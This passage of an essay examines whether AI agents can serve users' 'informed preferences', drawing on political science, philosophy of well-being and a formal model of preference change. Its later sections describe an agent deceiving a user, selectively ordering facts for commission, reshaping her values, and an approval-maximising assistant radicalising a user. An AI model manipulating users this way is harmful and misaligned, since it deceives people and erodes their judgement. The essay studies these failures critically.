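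The results also depend on what the researcher holds fixed. Richard Lau and David Redlawsk studied the same American elections as Bartels but took each voter's party loyalty, policy positions and view of the candidates' performance as given. By that measure, about 70% of voters chose the candidate who best matched their preferences. Bartels objects that those preferences may rest on errors. His own method has the opposite weakness, because it holds only social traits fixed and lets everything else change. Applied to Dana, it would keep her age and income but replace her loyalty to the firm with the loyalty typical of well-informed people of the same age and income.

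### Whether knowledge causes the difference

These gaps can be read as effects of information only if the model includes every trait that affects both what people know and how they vote. Tóka acknowledges this condition, which is hard to meet. For example, curious people probably learn more about politics, and they might also tire of an incumbent sooner. If the survey doesn't measure curiosity, the model will attribute its effect to knowledge, and raising everyone's knowledge to the maximum will partly simulate a more curious electorate.

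American data from 1992 to 2008 give some support to this worry. Researchers often infer an information effect when adding knowledge to the model makes it fit the votes significantly better. But in three of the five elections, the fit also improved significantly when the model instead included the number of adults in a respondent's household, which has no obvious bearing on anyone's vote. The simulated shifts also didn't follow several patterns one would expect if information caused them. The psychological traits of people who learn about politics may explain the shifts better.

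An experiment can avoid the problem. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, Martin Gilens (2001) gave specific facts to randomly chosen people in a national survey. Some learned that crime had been falling, and some learned how little of the federal budget goes to foreign aid. Those told about crime were less inclined to spend more on prisons, and those told about aid were less inclined to cut it. Since chance decided who received the facts, differences in curiosity can't explain these results.

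Tóka counts this experiment as support for simulations like Bartels's, and it does show that ignorance alters opinions. But Gilens also found that general political knowledge, which most of the simulations rely on, was a poor guide to the effect of particular facts. Someone can know which party controls the Senate and still believe that crime is rising. So the simulations may miss some effects of information while counting effects of personality as effects of information.

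Facts don't always change opinions. When James Kuklinski and colleagues (2000) gave people facts about welfare, their views on welfare policy hardly changed. People may have ignored the facts, or they may have understood them and still wanted the same policies. In the second case, their original opinions were the same as their informed ones.

Caplan adds in his post that preferences can cause knowledge. For example, people who know a lot about reptiles buy more of them, probably because they liked reptiles in the first place. He thinks this is less of a problem in politics, where few people study international trade for fun. It could be a serious problem for Dana's agent if the employees who know most about her firm's finances also own the most shares. Their knowledge may have made them confident, or they may have started reading the accounts after they bought.

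### Whom the well informed speak for

The simulation uses the preferences of well-informed renters to predict what a poorly informed renter would want. If there are few well-informed renters, the estimate depends on a handful of unusual people. It also depends on how finely the researcher divides the groups, because people in the same social position can respond to the same facts in opposite ways.

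The debate over the American tax cut of 2001 depended on this point. In a model that required everyone to respond to knowledge in the same way, better-informed people appeared much more likely to dislike the tax cut. When the model allowed liberals and conservatives to respond differently, this was not true of people who didn't call themselves liberals or Democrats. On a question like that, a simulation that averages over the two groups may wrongly predict that conservatives would agree with liberals if they knew more.

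Researchers can reply by letting the effect of knowledge vary across more kinds of people, as Bartels did for social traits in his 1996 study. But splitting a survey by income, region, religion and ideology leaves very few well-informed people in each group. This may be tolerable when estimating an election total, since an error about one small group has little effect on the result.

### Whether the informed view is better

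Well-informed people can also share a mistake. Between 1980 and 1988, when Reagan was president, American inflation fell from 13.5% to 4.1%. Yet in a 1988 survey, a majority of strong Democrats said it had got worse. Bartels reports that such misperceptions are often most common among people who do well on general questions about politics, because they follow the debate closely and pick up what their own side would like to be true. A simulation that gives everyone these people's level of knowledge therefore reproduces their mistakes as well.

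Gilens's approach deals with part of this, because a researcher can check that a fact is true before telling anyone. But somebody still has to choose the fact, which can affect the results. Telling people that crime has fallen for years may lower support for building prisons, and telling them that more criminals are now in prison may raise it again.

Even a simulation free of these faults would only show that informed people want something different. The political scientist Robert Erikson was respectful but unconvinced in his review of Althaus's book. According to a passage that Caplan quotes in *Erikson, Althaus, and Why I'm Grateful to be in Econ*, a fully informed electorate would be friendlier to free markets and more opposed to government services, but also more supportive of taxation. The poor would shift furthest to the right, so class divisions would shrink. Erikson remarks that this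 is far from what liberal reformers have in mind.

Caplan thinks Erikson assumes his colleagues will distrust the method because they dislike its results, though Caplan isn't sure Erikson shares their attitude. Disliking a result is no reason to reject it, but this one is surprising enough to justify another look at the data. Poor people who know a lot about politics might differ from other poor people in ways the survey didn't record. For instance, some may be students or come from richer families. If so, their opinions are weak evidence of what other poor people would think after learning more.

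Tóka tried a test that avoids judging anyone's policy opinions. If informed votes are better votes, countries whose elections come closer to the simulated result should end up with better government. He measured each election's gap as half the sum of the absolute differences between the parties' actual and simulated vote shares, so if one party gained five points and another lost five, the gap would be five. He then compared the gaps with ratings of corruption, the rule of law and four other aspects of government.

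Over a single term, Tóka found no relationship. Over pairs of elections in 25 countries, larger gaps went with less progress in controlling corruption (a correlation of −0.50) and in holding governments accountable (−0.48). The other four correlations were in the same direction but too weak to distinguish from chance. This evidence is slight, but it is the right kind to look for because nearly everyone wants less corruption. It can't show that informed people are right about taxes, because they may want different things even when they agree on the facts.

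### Informing real people

Researchers can also inform a small part of the public instead of simulating an informed public. James Fishkin designed the Deliberative Poll for this purpose. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and invite them to meet, usually for a weekend. Participants receive balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups with trained moderators, and question experts and politicians from competing sides. They then retake the original survey. Their new answers are meant to show what the whole public would think under similar conditions.

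One of the largest was America in One Room, which brought 523 registered voters to a hotel near Dallas in September 2019. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) describe the results in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* Before the event, 79% of Republican participants supported making undocumented immigrants return to their home countries before they could apply to live and work legally in the United States. Afterwards, 40% did. Democrats became less supportive of some expensive social programmes. A control group that stayed at home answered the same questions and changed much less, so events in the news can't explain the shift.

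The Republicans in the Deliberative Poll changed their own minds, so nobody had to assume that a well-informed Republican speaks for the others. But Gilens points out that a Deliberative Poll provides information and discussion together, so its results can't show how much each contributed. The Republicans may have learned something about immigration law. They may also have liked an immigrant in their group, or felt awkward defending a harsh policy in front of one. Only the first is clearly a correction of ignorance. Meeting someone whom a policy would affect could count as learning what the policy is like, or as pressure.

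The organisers could separate the two by giving some participants only the briefing materials. They would still have to decide what goes into the briefing. A panel with members from both sides makes that choice fairer, though it also tends to limit the debate to the arguments those sides already make.

Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, compared the simulations with Deliberative Polling on the same respondents and found broadly similar estimates. Both methods indicated that political awareness strongly affects individuals' stated preferences and that most of these effects cancel out in aggregate, but that public opinion still shifts substantially on a significant minority of issues.

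This agreement is the best evidence that the simulations measure something real, because the two methods have different weaknesses. A simulation can mistake the effect of a lasting trait such as curiosity for an effect of knowledge, but such traits don't change much over a weekend. The agreement also bears on a question Althaus raises in *The Temporal Dynamics of Information Effects* (2010), which is whether a public would really come to hold the simulated opinions if it learned more. Calling the effect of ignorance a bias implies that it might. In Sturgis's data, people who did learn more changed their opinions in roughly the way the simulations suggested. But the agreement is about the opinions of the sample as a whole, and the two methods could still disagree about most of the people in it.

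### From an electorate to one user

An election produces one government for everybody, so a researcher who wants to know whether ignorance changed the result only needs the total, but Dana's agent has to be right about what Dana herself would want. Suppose an agent serves 100 employees who have each ordered shares in their firm, and it estimates what each would want if informed. It wrongly concludes that 10 of them would cancel and that another 10 would go ahead. Its estimate of the total number of purchases is right, but it is wrong about 20 of the employees.

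Caplan discusses extending the method to consumers. He suspects that people who knew more about financial markets would put far more of their money into index funds, which spread it across many companies. But he warns that some consumers wouldn't change their choices however much they learned, and others might move the opposite way. The "error term" in a statistical model covers whatever the model can't explain, and Caplan thinks much of it may be individual taste. If nine in ten well-informed employees avoid buying shares in their employer, the tenth hasn't necessarily made a mistake, because she may be loyal to the firm, as Dana is.

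Paying people to become informed doesn't remove the difficulty, at least in theory. Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025), in *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, consider a company that wants to know how much people will value a new product once they understand it. They propose asking people what they would pay, but first offering each person a large bonus for accurately predicting the average answer. In the favourable case, people keep learning until their remaining errors are unrelated to each other. The errors then cancel out, so the average answer approaches the true average value.

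But Camara and colleagues also prove that no such scheme can offer the same guarantees for some other quantities, such as how many people would buy at a given price. An invented example shows why an accurate average isn't enough. Ten people would each value a product at $10 if they understood it, but five say $15 and five say $5. The average is right, but at a price of $12, five people appear willing to buy when none would if they were informed. An agent deciding whether to place Dana's order has the same problem, because it needs to know whether one person's informed valuation is above or below a threshold.

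Gilens's experiment is closer to Dana's situation than the simulations are, because she lacks one fact, which her agent can give her without making her an expert on finance. In the experiment, specific facts had the largest effect on people who already knew a lot about politics, presumably because they could see the implications. If the same is true of money, a user who has never read a company's accounts may learn that it could default on a loan without realising that her shares in it could become worthless. The agent would have to explain that too, combining information with discussion as a Deliberative Poll does.

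Estimates about groups still give an agent a starting point. If most well-informed employees avoid large stakes in their own firm, the agent has a good reason to raise the subject with Dana before it buys. But it would need evidence about Dana herself to conclude that she would cancel the order.

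## Whether there is a fact about what the informed user would want

More evidence about Dana helps only if there is a fact for it to reveal. An agent may misjudge the resale value of her car, but the price somebody eventually pays will show by how much. There may be no such check on an estimate of what she would want if she were informed. That question may have a true answer that is hard to find, or it may have several answers and nothing that makes one of them correct.

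Philosophers ran into this problem while trying to say what makes something good for a person. The simplest theory is that something is good for a person if they want it. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) gives the counterexample of someone who wants a strong drug and doesn't know its long-term effects. Many philosophers therefore turned to what people would want if they were informed. The informed-preference standard makes a smaller claim, about how an assistant should act rather than what is good for a person, but it also relies on what the person would want if informed.

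### Desires that survive the facts

Richard Brandt proposed an influential test of desires in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), which he called "cognitive psychotherapy". As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, the person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. A desire is rational if it survives this process and irrational otherwise. Nobody may praise, reward or relax the person during it, because that could bring in someone else's values.

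Brandt was mainly interested in things people want for their own sake, so Dana's loyalty to her firm would have to pass the test too. Nothing in the loan filing shows that her loyalty is mistaken, but it might still fade if she kept picturing how the firm had treated people like her, and Brandt would then call it irrational. If a colleague's loyalty faded and hers didn't, that wouldn't count against hers, because each person's result depends only on that person's own response.

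Sennett objects that some desires count as rational merely because facts don't change them. A man may go on drinking after losing his job and his family, even though he knows exactly what drink has done to him, and his desire would still count as rational. Brandt accepted this result for desires that people learn so firmly in childhood that nothing can extinguish them. Sennett suggests a third category, non-rational, for desires that facts neither strengthen nor weaken. That seems a better description of Ted's craving for cigarettes. An agent can discount the craving because Ted has disowned it, not because he is uninformed.

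### Why the informed self gives advice

Suppose an agent asks what a fully informed Dana would want for herself. She wouldn't want to read the filing, because she would already know what is in it. The agent would then wrongly conclude that the actual Dana, who hasn't read the filing, has no use for it.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids this mistake, which philosophers call the "conditional fallacy", by having the informed self give advice. He imagines a person, A, and an improved version, A+, who knows everything about A and his circumstances, can imagine all of it vividly, and never errs in choosing means to an end. The test is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's place. An informed Dana, imagining what it is like not to know about the loan, would want the actual Dana to read the filing. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) presents the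 advice version as Railton's way around the fallacy.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but can't tell this from how he feels, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, even though Lonnie will find them unpleasant. Tad, another traveller in the same condition, drinks clear fluids and soon feels better.

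Railton thinks there is a fact here, and that it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of the state of his body, his tastes and the drinks available. Lonnie-Plus recommends them because of those facts, but his recommendation doesn't make them good. The same facts explain why Tad recovers and Lonnie doesn't.

Lonnie is an easy case because he already wants to feel better. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) describes David, who is also miserable abroad and doesn't know there is a music festival near his apartment. If David loves music, his informed self would presumably want him to go. But suppose David has never cared for music and his informed self has come to love it. David might feel nothing at the festival, and it is hard to see why his informed self's enthusiasm should count. Zhuang concludes that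 Railton must appeal either to what David already wants, which makes the value depend on David's state of mind after all, or to what the informed David wants, which may give the actual David no reason to go.

Shemmer finds a related gap in Railton's theory. An informed man who has developed a taste for fine wine knows that his actual self wouldn't enjoy it enough to justify the price, so he has to adjust his own preferences before giving advice, and Railton doesn't explain how. Telling the adviser to be benevolent would be circular, because benevolence means promoting the other person's good, which the theory was supposed to define. The circularity matters less for an assistant, which doesn't need a definition of the good, but it still has to decide how an informed Dana would weigh things on behalf of the Dana who placed the order.

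### Lives that one mind can't compare

A description may not be enough to teach someone what it is like to raise a child or live in a monastery, so a fully informed adviser would need to have experienced every life open to the person. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argues that this makes the approach unworkable.

Sobel considers two ways the adviser could get the experience. She could live the lives one after another and remember them all, but then she would get the later ones wrong. Nobody who remembers twenty careers can feel what a nervous beginner feels on her first day at work. Or she could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. She would then have experienced each life properly, but her judgement of the lives might change over time, and Sobel sees no way to decide which verdict is right.

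Connie Rosati made a similar argument in 1995. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, uses ice cream to explain it. Choosing peach over licorice doesn't change a person's tastes, so she can try both and compare. Deciding whether to become a sympathetic person or to live in "resolute obtuseness" is different, because each life develops some sensibilities and destroys others, and only a certain sort of person can appreciate each one. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

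Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. People also often make rough comparisons between lives. A man who married after years of being single may misremember some of his old life, but he isn't merely guessing when he says which life he prefers. The objection does rule out a complete ranking of every life a person could lead, but some lives could still be better than others, just as some people are bald even though baldness has no sharp boundary.

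Dana's agent rarely needs to compare whole lives. Dana can understand owning shares in her firm without having lived as a shareholder. But if she has never been short of money, she may find it harder to grasp what losing her job and her savings together would be like, so even her decision involves a little of the problem Sobel describes.

### An adviser the user wouldn't recognize

Rosati also argued that the informed self might lack authority even if such a self could exist. Norlin gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how this makes them feel, her informed self needs empathy, which the woman lacks. The woman may reply that an empathetic stranger's wishes are no concern of hers, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-lover would want it.

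Railton's advice version works well for the pie case, since a sensible adviser wouldn't order chocolate for someone who hates it. It works less well for the blunt friend, because her adviser's sympathy for the friends could affect what the adviser wants her to do, as well as what the adviser wants for herself.

Rosati doesn't require the adviser to be the same person in the ordinary sense. As Shemmer reports, she allows the informed view some authority if it addresses the concerns that led the person to seek a wider view. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers Rosati by including among people's motivations their ideals about what kind of person to be. If the blunt woman wishes she were kinder, the empathetic adviser appeals to something she already cares about. If she has no such wish, her indifference to the advice is more reasonable.

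This lets an agent check whether the actual user would recognize the concern behind the advice. Dana worries about paying her rent, so she would see why it matters that her job and savings both depend on one firm. She would have much less reason to listen to a version of herself who had read every company's accounts and now found loyalty childish.

### The same facts in a different order

In 1988 the philosopher David Velleman criticized Brandt's idea that a person should consider the facts in an "ideally vivid" way. A fact can be presented in words, pictures or a story, and all of these can be accurate and vivid but affect what a person wants differently. Brandt can't tell people to pick whichever form produces the best desire, because the test was meant to reveal which desires are best. Giving someone every form doesn't solve the problem either, since one has to come first and the order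 could affect what they want.

Railton thought that people usually have a fairly definite idea of how a small change in someone's beliefs would alter their desires. For example, if Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to drink it. A large change in belief can be made up of many small ones, so one could work out step by step what the fully informed person would want. But this works only if the order of the steps doesn't affect the result, which Railton called "a big 'if'".

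A constructed case shows how it could fail. Dana learns that her firm may default on its loan, and that in the last downturn its managers cut their own pay so that nobody would lose their job. In both versions she understands the default risk equally well and expects the shares to leave her $2,000 worse off than a diversified fund. She also knows that her money would go to whoever sells the shares. She still wants to own them to share in the firm's fortunes, and at the start this is worth $3,000 to her.

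If she reads about the loan first, she feels that the managers have gambled with her livelihood, and she loses half her loyalty. Learning about the pay cuts then restores only a little of it. If she learns about the pay cuts first, she sees the managers as people who stand by their staff. When she then reads about the loan, she regards it as trouble that everyone at the firm shares, and her loyalty doesn't fall at all.

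| Constructed case | Value of loyalty at the start | After the first fact | After the second fact | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan first | $3,000 | $1,500 | $1,900 | Fund |
| Pay cuts first | $3,000 | $3,400 | $3,400 | Shares |

In each version Dana rereads both documents, sleeps on it and doesn't change her mind. She ends up with the same information whether she learns about the loan or the pay cuts first, but the order changes what she wants. Neither version of her has made a mistake about the firm that the other could point out. If Dana's preferences depend on order in this way, there are facts about what she would do after learning things in a particular order, but no fact about whether she would buy the shares if informed.

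Real people are sensitive to presentation. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened to kill 600. When the cautious programme was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble, but only 22% did when it was described as letting 400 people die.

It is less clear how long such effects last. Chong and Druckman (2010), in *Dynamic Public Opinion*, gave people opposing arguments about public issues. When days or weeks separated the arguments, most people gave more weight to the later one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But those who weighed the information carefully as it arrived tended to keep their first opinions. An informed self wouldn't forget, so the fading doesn't threaten the standard. The careful people are more of a problem, because they resemble Dana in the constructed case. Still, they were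 judging public issues, and the result doesn't show that someone would reach a different permanent decision about her own savings.

Testing this on one person is difficult, because a person can learn a fact for the first time only once. Railton also notes that merely reflecting on one's preferences tends to change them, so even careful questioning may alter the preferences it is meant to measure.

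### Whether the reasons for informing someone support full information

Another criticism concerns the reason for appealing to an informed self at all. David Enoch compares improving people's wants to repairing a watch. People repair a watch because there is a correct time, whatever the watch reads. If the reading itself made the time correct, a repair would be pointless. Similarly, if people's wants make things good for them, why improve those wants before consulting them?

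Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers that information shows people what they are choosing. He imagines a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that the marriage would be miserable. She wants the marriage she pictures, which isn't available. Correcting the picture lets her wants apply to the real options. This is a good answer to Enoch, but it supports only information about the options, so it doesn't justify acquainting Dana with monastic life before asking her about shares.

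Don Loeb argued in 1995 that full information raises further problems. Learning everything relevant could take many lifetimes. If the theory instead counts only what science has discovered so far, what is good for someone changes whenever science advances, and smoking would have been fine for a person who died before anyone discovered its dangers. This is a serious problem for a theory of what is good for people, but a much smaller one for an assistant, which can act only on what somebody knows at the time.

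In *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Murphy (1999) drops the informed self and goes by people's actual desires. Lonnie's case doesn't obviously need a Lonnie-Plus. He wants the milk because he wants to feel better, and milk won't make him feel better, so his own desires already count against it. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood also defends actual desires, including badly informed ones.

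Going by people's actual desires has a well-known problem. Raibley (2010), in *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*, recalls a case from Derek Parfit in which someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an intense desire for another dose, which will always be available and will give you no pleasure. If satisfying strong desires makes a life go well, you should accept, but nearly everyone would refuse. Giving the addict more information wouldn't solve the problem, because the addict isn't missing any. Raibley proposes going by what people value, meaning what they think matters, and discounting mere urges.

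Murphy's approach is attractive for an assistant because the assistant can judge a choice against an aim the user already has. Dana's agent can say that the shares are a bad way to make her savings grow if it knows about the firm and her aim, and there are facts about both. It doesn't need to know what she would be like if she knew everything.

### Correcting less and claiming less

Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply to full information, where the adviser knows everything about the options. They don't rule out an adviser who knows only as much as the person is capable of knowing. Rosati herself writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. A defender of the standard could therefore have an agent correct only the mistakes that are relevant to the decision.

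Shemmer's examples show where such corrections work. In one, a man is about to drink a glass of petrol, thinking it is gin. His informed self can justify telling him to put it down, because he wants to stay alive and someone could show him what is in the glass. In another, he has only eaten chocolate ice cream, but his informed self has tried vanilla and prefers it. Shemmer argues that the informed self can't justify recommending vanilla unless it serves something the man already wants. That seems too strict, since most people want to find out what they like, and a friend who knows their tastes can reasonably suggest a flavour. But the suggestion only gives him a reason to try vanilla and doesn't justify intervening in the way that the warning about petrol justifies taking the glass away.

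An agent imagining what an informed person would want also needs to know which parts of that person to leave unchanged. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* (Noggle 1999) separates the central concerns that make someone who they are from more peripheral ones. On a limited view of this kind, an agent could freely revise Dana's beliefs about the loan but would not imagine her without a loyalty that was central to her.

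Limiting the corrections removes a lot of indeterminacy, because ten facts can be learned in more than 3.6 million orders but two facts in only two orders. But Dana's choice depended on the order of just two facts, both relevant, so the agent also needs a rule for cases where reasonable versions of her disagree.

One rule is to act only on preferences that a user would have under every reasonable idealization of her. She has an informed preference for option *a* over option *b* only if she would prefer *a* under all of these idealizations. If she would prefer *a* under some and *b* under others, she has no definite informed preference between the two options.

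Dana's agent might consider four versions of her, which differ in what she learns first and in whether her loyalty counts as a value or as a bias to remove:

| | Loan first | Pay cuts first |
|---|---|---|
| **Loyalty counts as a value** | Fund | Shares |
| **Loyalty counts as a bias** | Fund | Fund |

The four versions of Dana disagree about the purchase, so the agent can't justify either choice as what an informed Dana would want. The three-to-one majority for the fund doesn't change this, because the versions aren't independent evidence of a fact about what she would want, and the agent could produce a different majority by adding more versions in which loyalty counts as a value. But all four would want Dana to hear about the loan before she commits her savings, and none would want to pay a needlessly high fee for the trade. The agent can act on those points with some confidence even though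 it has no answer about the shares.

The rule depends heavily on which idealizations count as reasonable. If the set includes a Dana who has watched only the firm's promotional films, the versions will agree on very little. If it contains only one version, the developer's assumptions determine every verdict. Based on the earlier objections, an agent can leave out versions of Dana who believe something false about her options, who lack a fact that would matter to her, or who no longer care about what is central to her. People will still disagree about whether some of the remaining versions are reasonable. A cautious agent would keep those in and accept that it will reach fewer verdicts.

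Where the versions disagree, the agent can treat the matter as open and ask. When Dana's agent asks which account to pay from, she probably has an answer already, but when it tells her about the loan and asks whether she still wants the shares, she may have no answer until she makes up her mind. The earlier calculation of when to ask used *p*, the chance that the agent correctly guesses what the user would want. If there is no fact about what she would want, *p* has no value, and the agent can't claim to be 90% sure and act without asking. Even asking can influence her decision, because the agent has to tell her the facts in some order.

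### Which requests have an answer

For many everyday requests, there is a definite answer about what the informed user would want, because the user has a clear aim and the requested option fails to serve it. A customer who needs an 8K television doesn't want one with a lower resolution. A traveller doesn't want a connecting flight that leaves before her first flight lands, and someone with a nut allergy doesn't want a cake with almonds in it. In each case, one missing fact settles what the person would want, and it makes no difference when or how vividly they learn it.

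Other requests have several equally good answers. If an informed user would be happy with either of two restaurants, her agent can book either. Railton allows for ties like this and regards them as harmless. Dana's case is different because each informed version of her would object to what another one wants.

There is often no definite answer to what an informed user would want in decisions about careers, relationships and faith, because the choice changes the person who has to judge it. The philosopher L. A. Paul compares such decisions to choosing whether to become a vampire (*Becoming a Vampire*). People naturally want to choose by imagining what each future would be like, but they can't imagine an experience unlike any they have had. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist describes someone who will prefer being unmarried if she marries and being married if she doesn't. Even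 perfect foresight wouldn't help her choose, because whichever option she takes, she will prefer the other.

In a harder example from Shemmer, a man's informed self converts to a religion, which his information permits but doesn't require. The convert thinks his actual self should convert too, but the actual man finds this unreasonable. An assistant that sided with the convert would treat one permissible response to the evidence as the only correct one. It would make the same error if it sided with an informed self who had lost his faith.

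Even these decisions include questions that facts can settle. Someone who wants to become a nurse should know if the course she has picked doesn't lead to a licence, and someone about to move abroad for a partner should know if the visa won't let her work. An assistant can correct such mistakes without taking a view on whether nursing or the partner is right for her. Dana's order is similarly mixed. The filing can correct her false hopes about the firm's finances, but she may not yet have decided how much her loyalty should count once she has read it.

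## Whether the standard permits manipulation

Dana will probably decide how much her loyalty counts while talking to her agent, and the agent can help her think it through or push her toward an answer. Manipulation means influencing someone in a way that bypasses or exploits their judgement instead of engaging it. The informed-preference standard has no explicit rule against this. Its test is whether users get what they would want if they were informed, and a trick can sometimes achieve that faster than an explanation.

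According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), manipulation always does some harm as a process because it undermines a person's ability to deliberate, whether or not it also leads to a bad outcome. If the standard applies only to outcomes, an agent can satisfy it and still damage a user's ability to decide for themselves.

### Three ways to manipulate Dana

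The simplest way to get Dana to choose what she would choose if informed is to steer her by whatever means work. Suppose the agent has correctly worked out that an informed Dana would choose a diversified fund. Explaining the loan would take ten minutes and might not convince her. So the agent falsely tells her that her colleagues are all selling their shares and that the fund closes to new investors tonight. She switches, and ends up with what her informed self would have chosen.

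The agent can also choose what Dana learns. In the constructed case, hearing about the loan before the managers' pay cuts led her to the fund instead of the shares. Without saying anything false, an agent whose developer earns commission on the fund could start with the loan, add an account of workers who lost everything, and never mention the pay cuts. The agent could make the same selection when it estimates what an informed Dana would want, by imagining a Dana who has read only the frightening material and then reporting that this imagined Dana agrees.

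Finally, the agent can change Dana herself. Over a year, it might send her every story it finds about a firm that betrayed its staff, and congratulate her whenever she puts her own interests first. By the time she considers investing, she thinks loyalty to an employer is childish. She reads everything relevant, picks the fund and thanks the agent. The agent has estimated her informed preference accurately, but only because it changed her into someone who has that preference.

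### A model in which preferences change

The danger of changing people until they approve is the subject of a formal model by Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. AI researchers usually describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores the result. The agent tries to maximise its total score. In the version by Carroll and colleagues, the person doing the scoring can change too. It has five parts:

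- *s*, the state of the outside world.
- θ, the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods.
- *a*, the assistant's action.
- *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), the probability that the world and the person move to the new states *s*′ and θ′.
- *R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), the score that the person gives to this step when in cognitive state θ.

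If one policy for the assistant is best when judged from every cognitive state the person could reach, the assistant can follow it. If there is no such policy, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous. The best policy then depends on which cognitive state is used to judge it, and their formal model doesn't specify which to use.

Their main example is Bob, whose assistant can show him conspiracy content or do nothing. The content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he stays one for as long as the assistant keeps showing it. If it stops, he returns to normal. He scores each action as follows:

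| | Assistant does nothing | Assistant shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he naturally is | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see the content, even when he would enjoy it, while the conspiracy theorist always wants to see it, even when he would hate it. No policy is best for both, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the assistant maximises Bob's total approval, scoring each step by what he thinks at that moment. Over *n* steps, doing nothing scores 10*n*. Showing him the content scores −100 the first time, when he still objects, and 100 at every later step, for a total of 100*n* − 200. Doing nothing scores higher over two steps, by 20 to 0, but influencing him scores higher over three, by 100 to 30. An assistant that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even if nobody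 programmed it to do so.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who can change from one cognitive state to another but can't change back. If the changed person gives higher scores on average than the original ever would, an assistant that maximises approval as it arises will cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. They also construct a case in which both versions of a person would rather the assistant did nothing. The assistant influences the person anyway, because the influenced version gives higher scores to everything.

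One remedy is to judge everything by the person's initial preferences, so that the assistant gains nothing by changing them. This protects Bob if he starts out natural. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant learns his preferences, it will keep showing him the content. If he begins to recover by chance, it will pull him back, because he would have wanted that when it learned his preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences every month might not help, since Bob, once locked in, would keep asking for the same content.

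Holding a user's initial preferences fixed can even give an assistant a reason to change the user. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet, although a poet's life wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry. He hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him for the sake of an ambition he no longer has.

### Eight objectives, none of them satisfactory

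Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose evaluations count.

| Objective | How it judges the assistant's actions | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | By what the person thinks at each moment | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final | By what the person thinks at the end | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist even if there is only one step |
| Initial | By what the person thought at the start | Locks in bad preferences, and pushes Derek into a life he hates |
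| Natural shifts | By what the person would have thought at each moment without the assistant | Still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time | By what the person thinks at each moment, but the assistant may not alter how their preferences develop | Rules out helpful influence, and often leaves the assistant doing nothing |
| Myopic | By what the person thinks now, looking one step ahead | Serves clickbait, which pleases at once and costs trust later |
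| Privileged | By one version of the person, chosen as the correct one | Someone has to choose the version, and serving it can still push Derek into poetry |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every version of the person must find the result at least as good as if the assistant had done nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

The informed-preference standard most resembles the privileged objective, with the informed self as the chosen version. This is my inference, since Carroll and colleagues don't equate the two. But they include ideal-observer theories and methods that correct for cognitive biases under the privileged objective, and they say the methods might count as attempts to recover informed preferences.

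The standard rules out radicalising Bob, because conspiracy theories are mostly false and an informed Bob wouldn't believe them or want more of them. It is harder to apply to Diana, who is lying on the couch, tired and scrolling through bad news. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised, she wishes it would always nudge her, even when she is tired. Many people think the trainer should nudge Diana and that nobody should radicalise Bob, but the two cases have identical scores, so the mathematics can't explain the difference. Information explains only Bob's case, because Diana may know as much about exercise when she is tired as when she is energetic. Whoever builds the trainer has to decide which of Diana's preferences to treat as her real ones, much as Dana's agent has to decide whether her loyalty is a value or a bias.

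The standard also stops resembling the privileged objective if the agent consults the informed self too late. If the agent asks what Dana would want after a year of its influence, it is using something close to the final objective. Hindsight ratings from real users carry the same risk. Liang and colleagues kept the chatbot's words out of the simulated outcomes, but that wouldn't stop a chatbot from earning better ratings by changing what people want.

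Requiring an unambiguous improvement is much like acting only on preferences that every reasonable version of Dana shares. This requirement permits some influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided would be worst, so an assistant may encourage either career. However, the requirement would not allow Diana's trainer to get her off the couch.

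### How far conversation moves people

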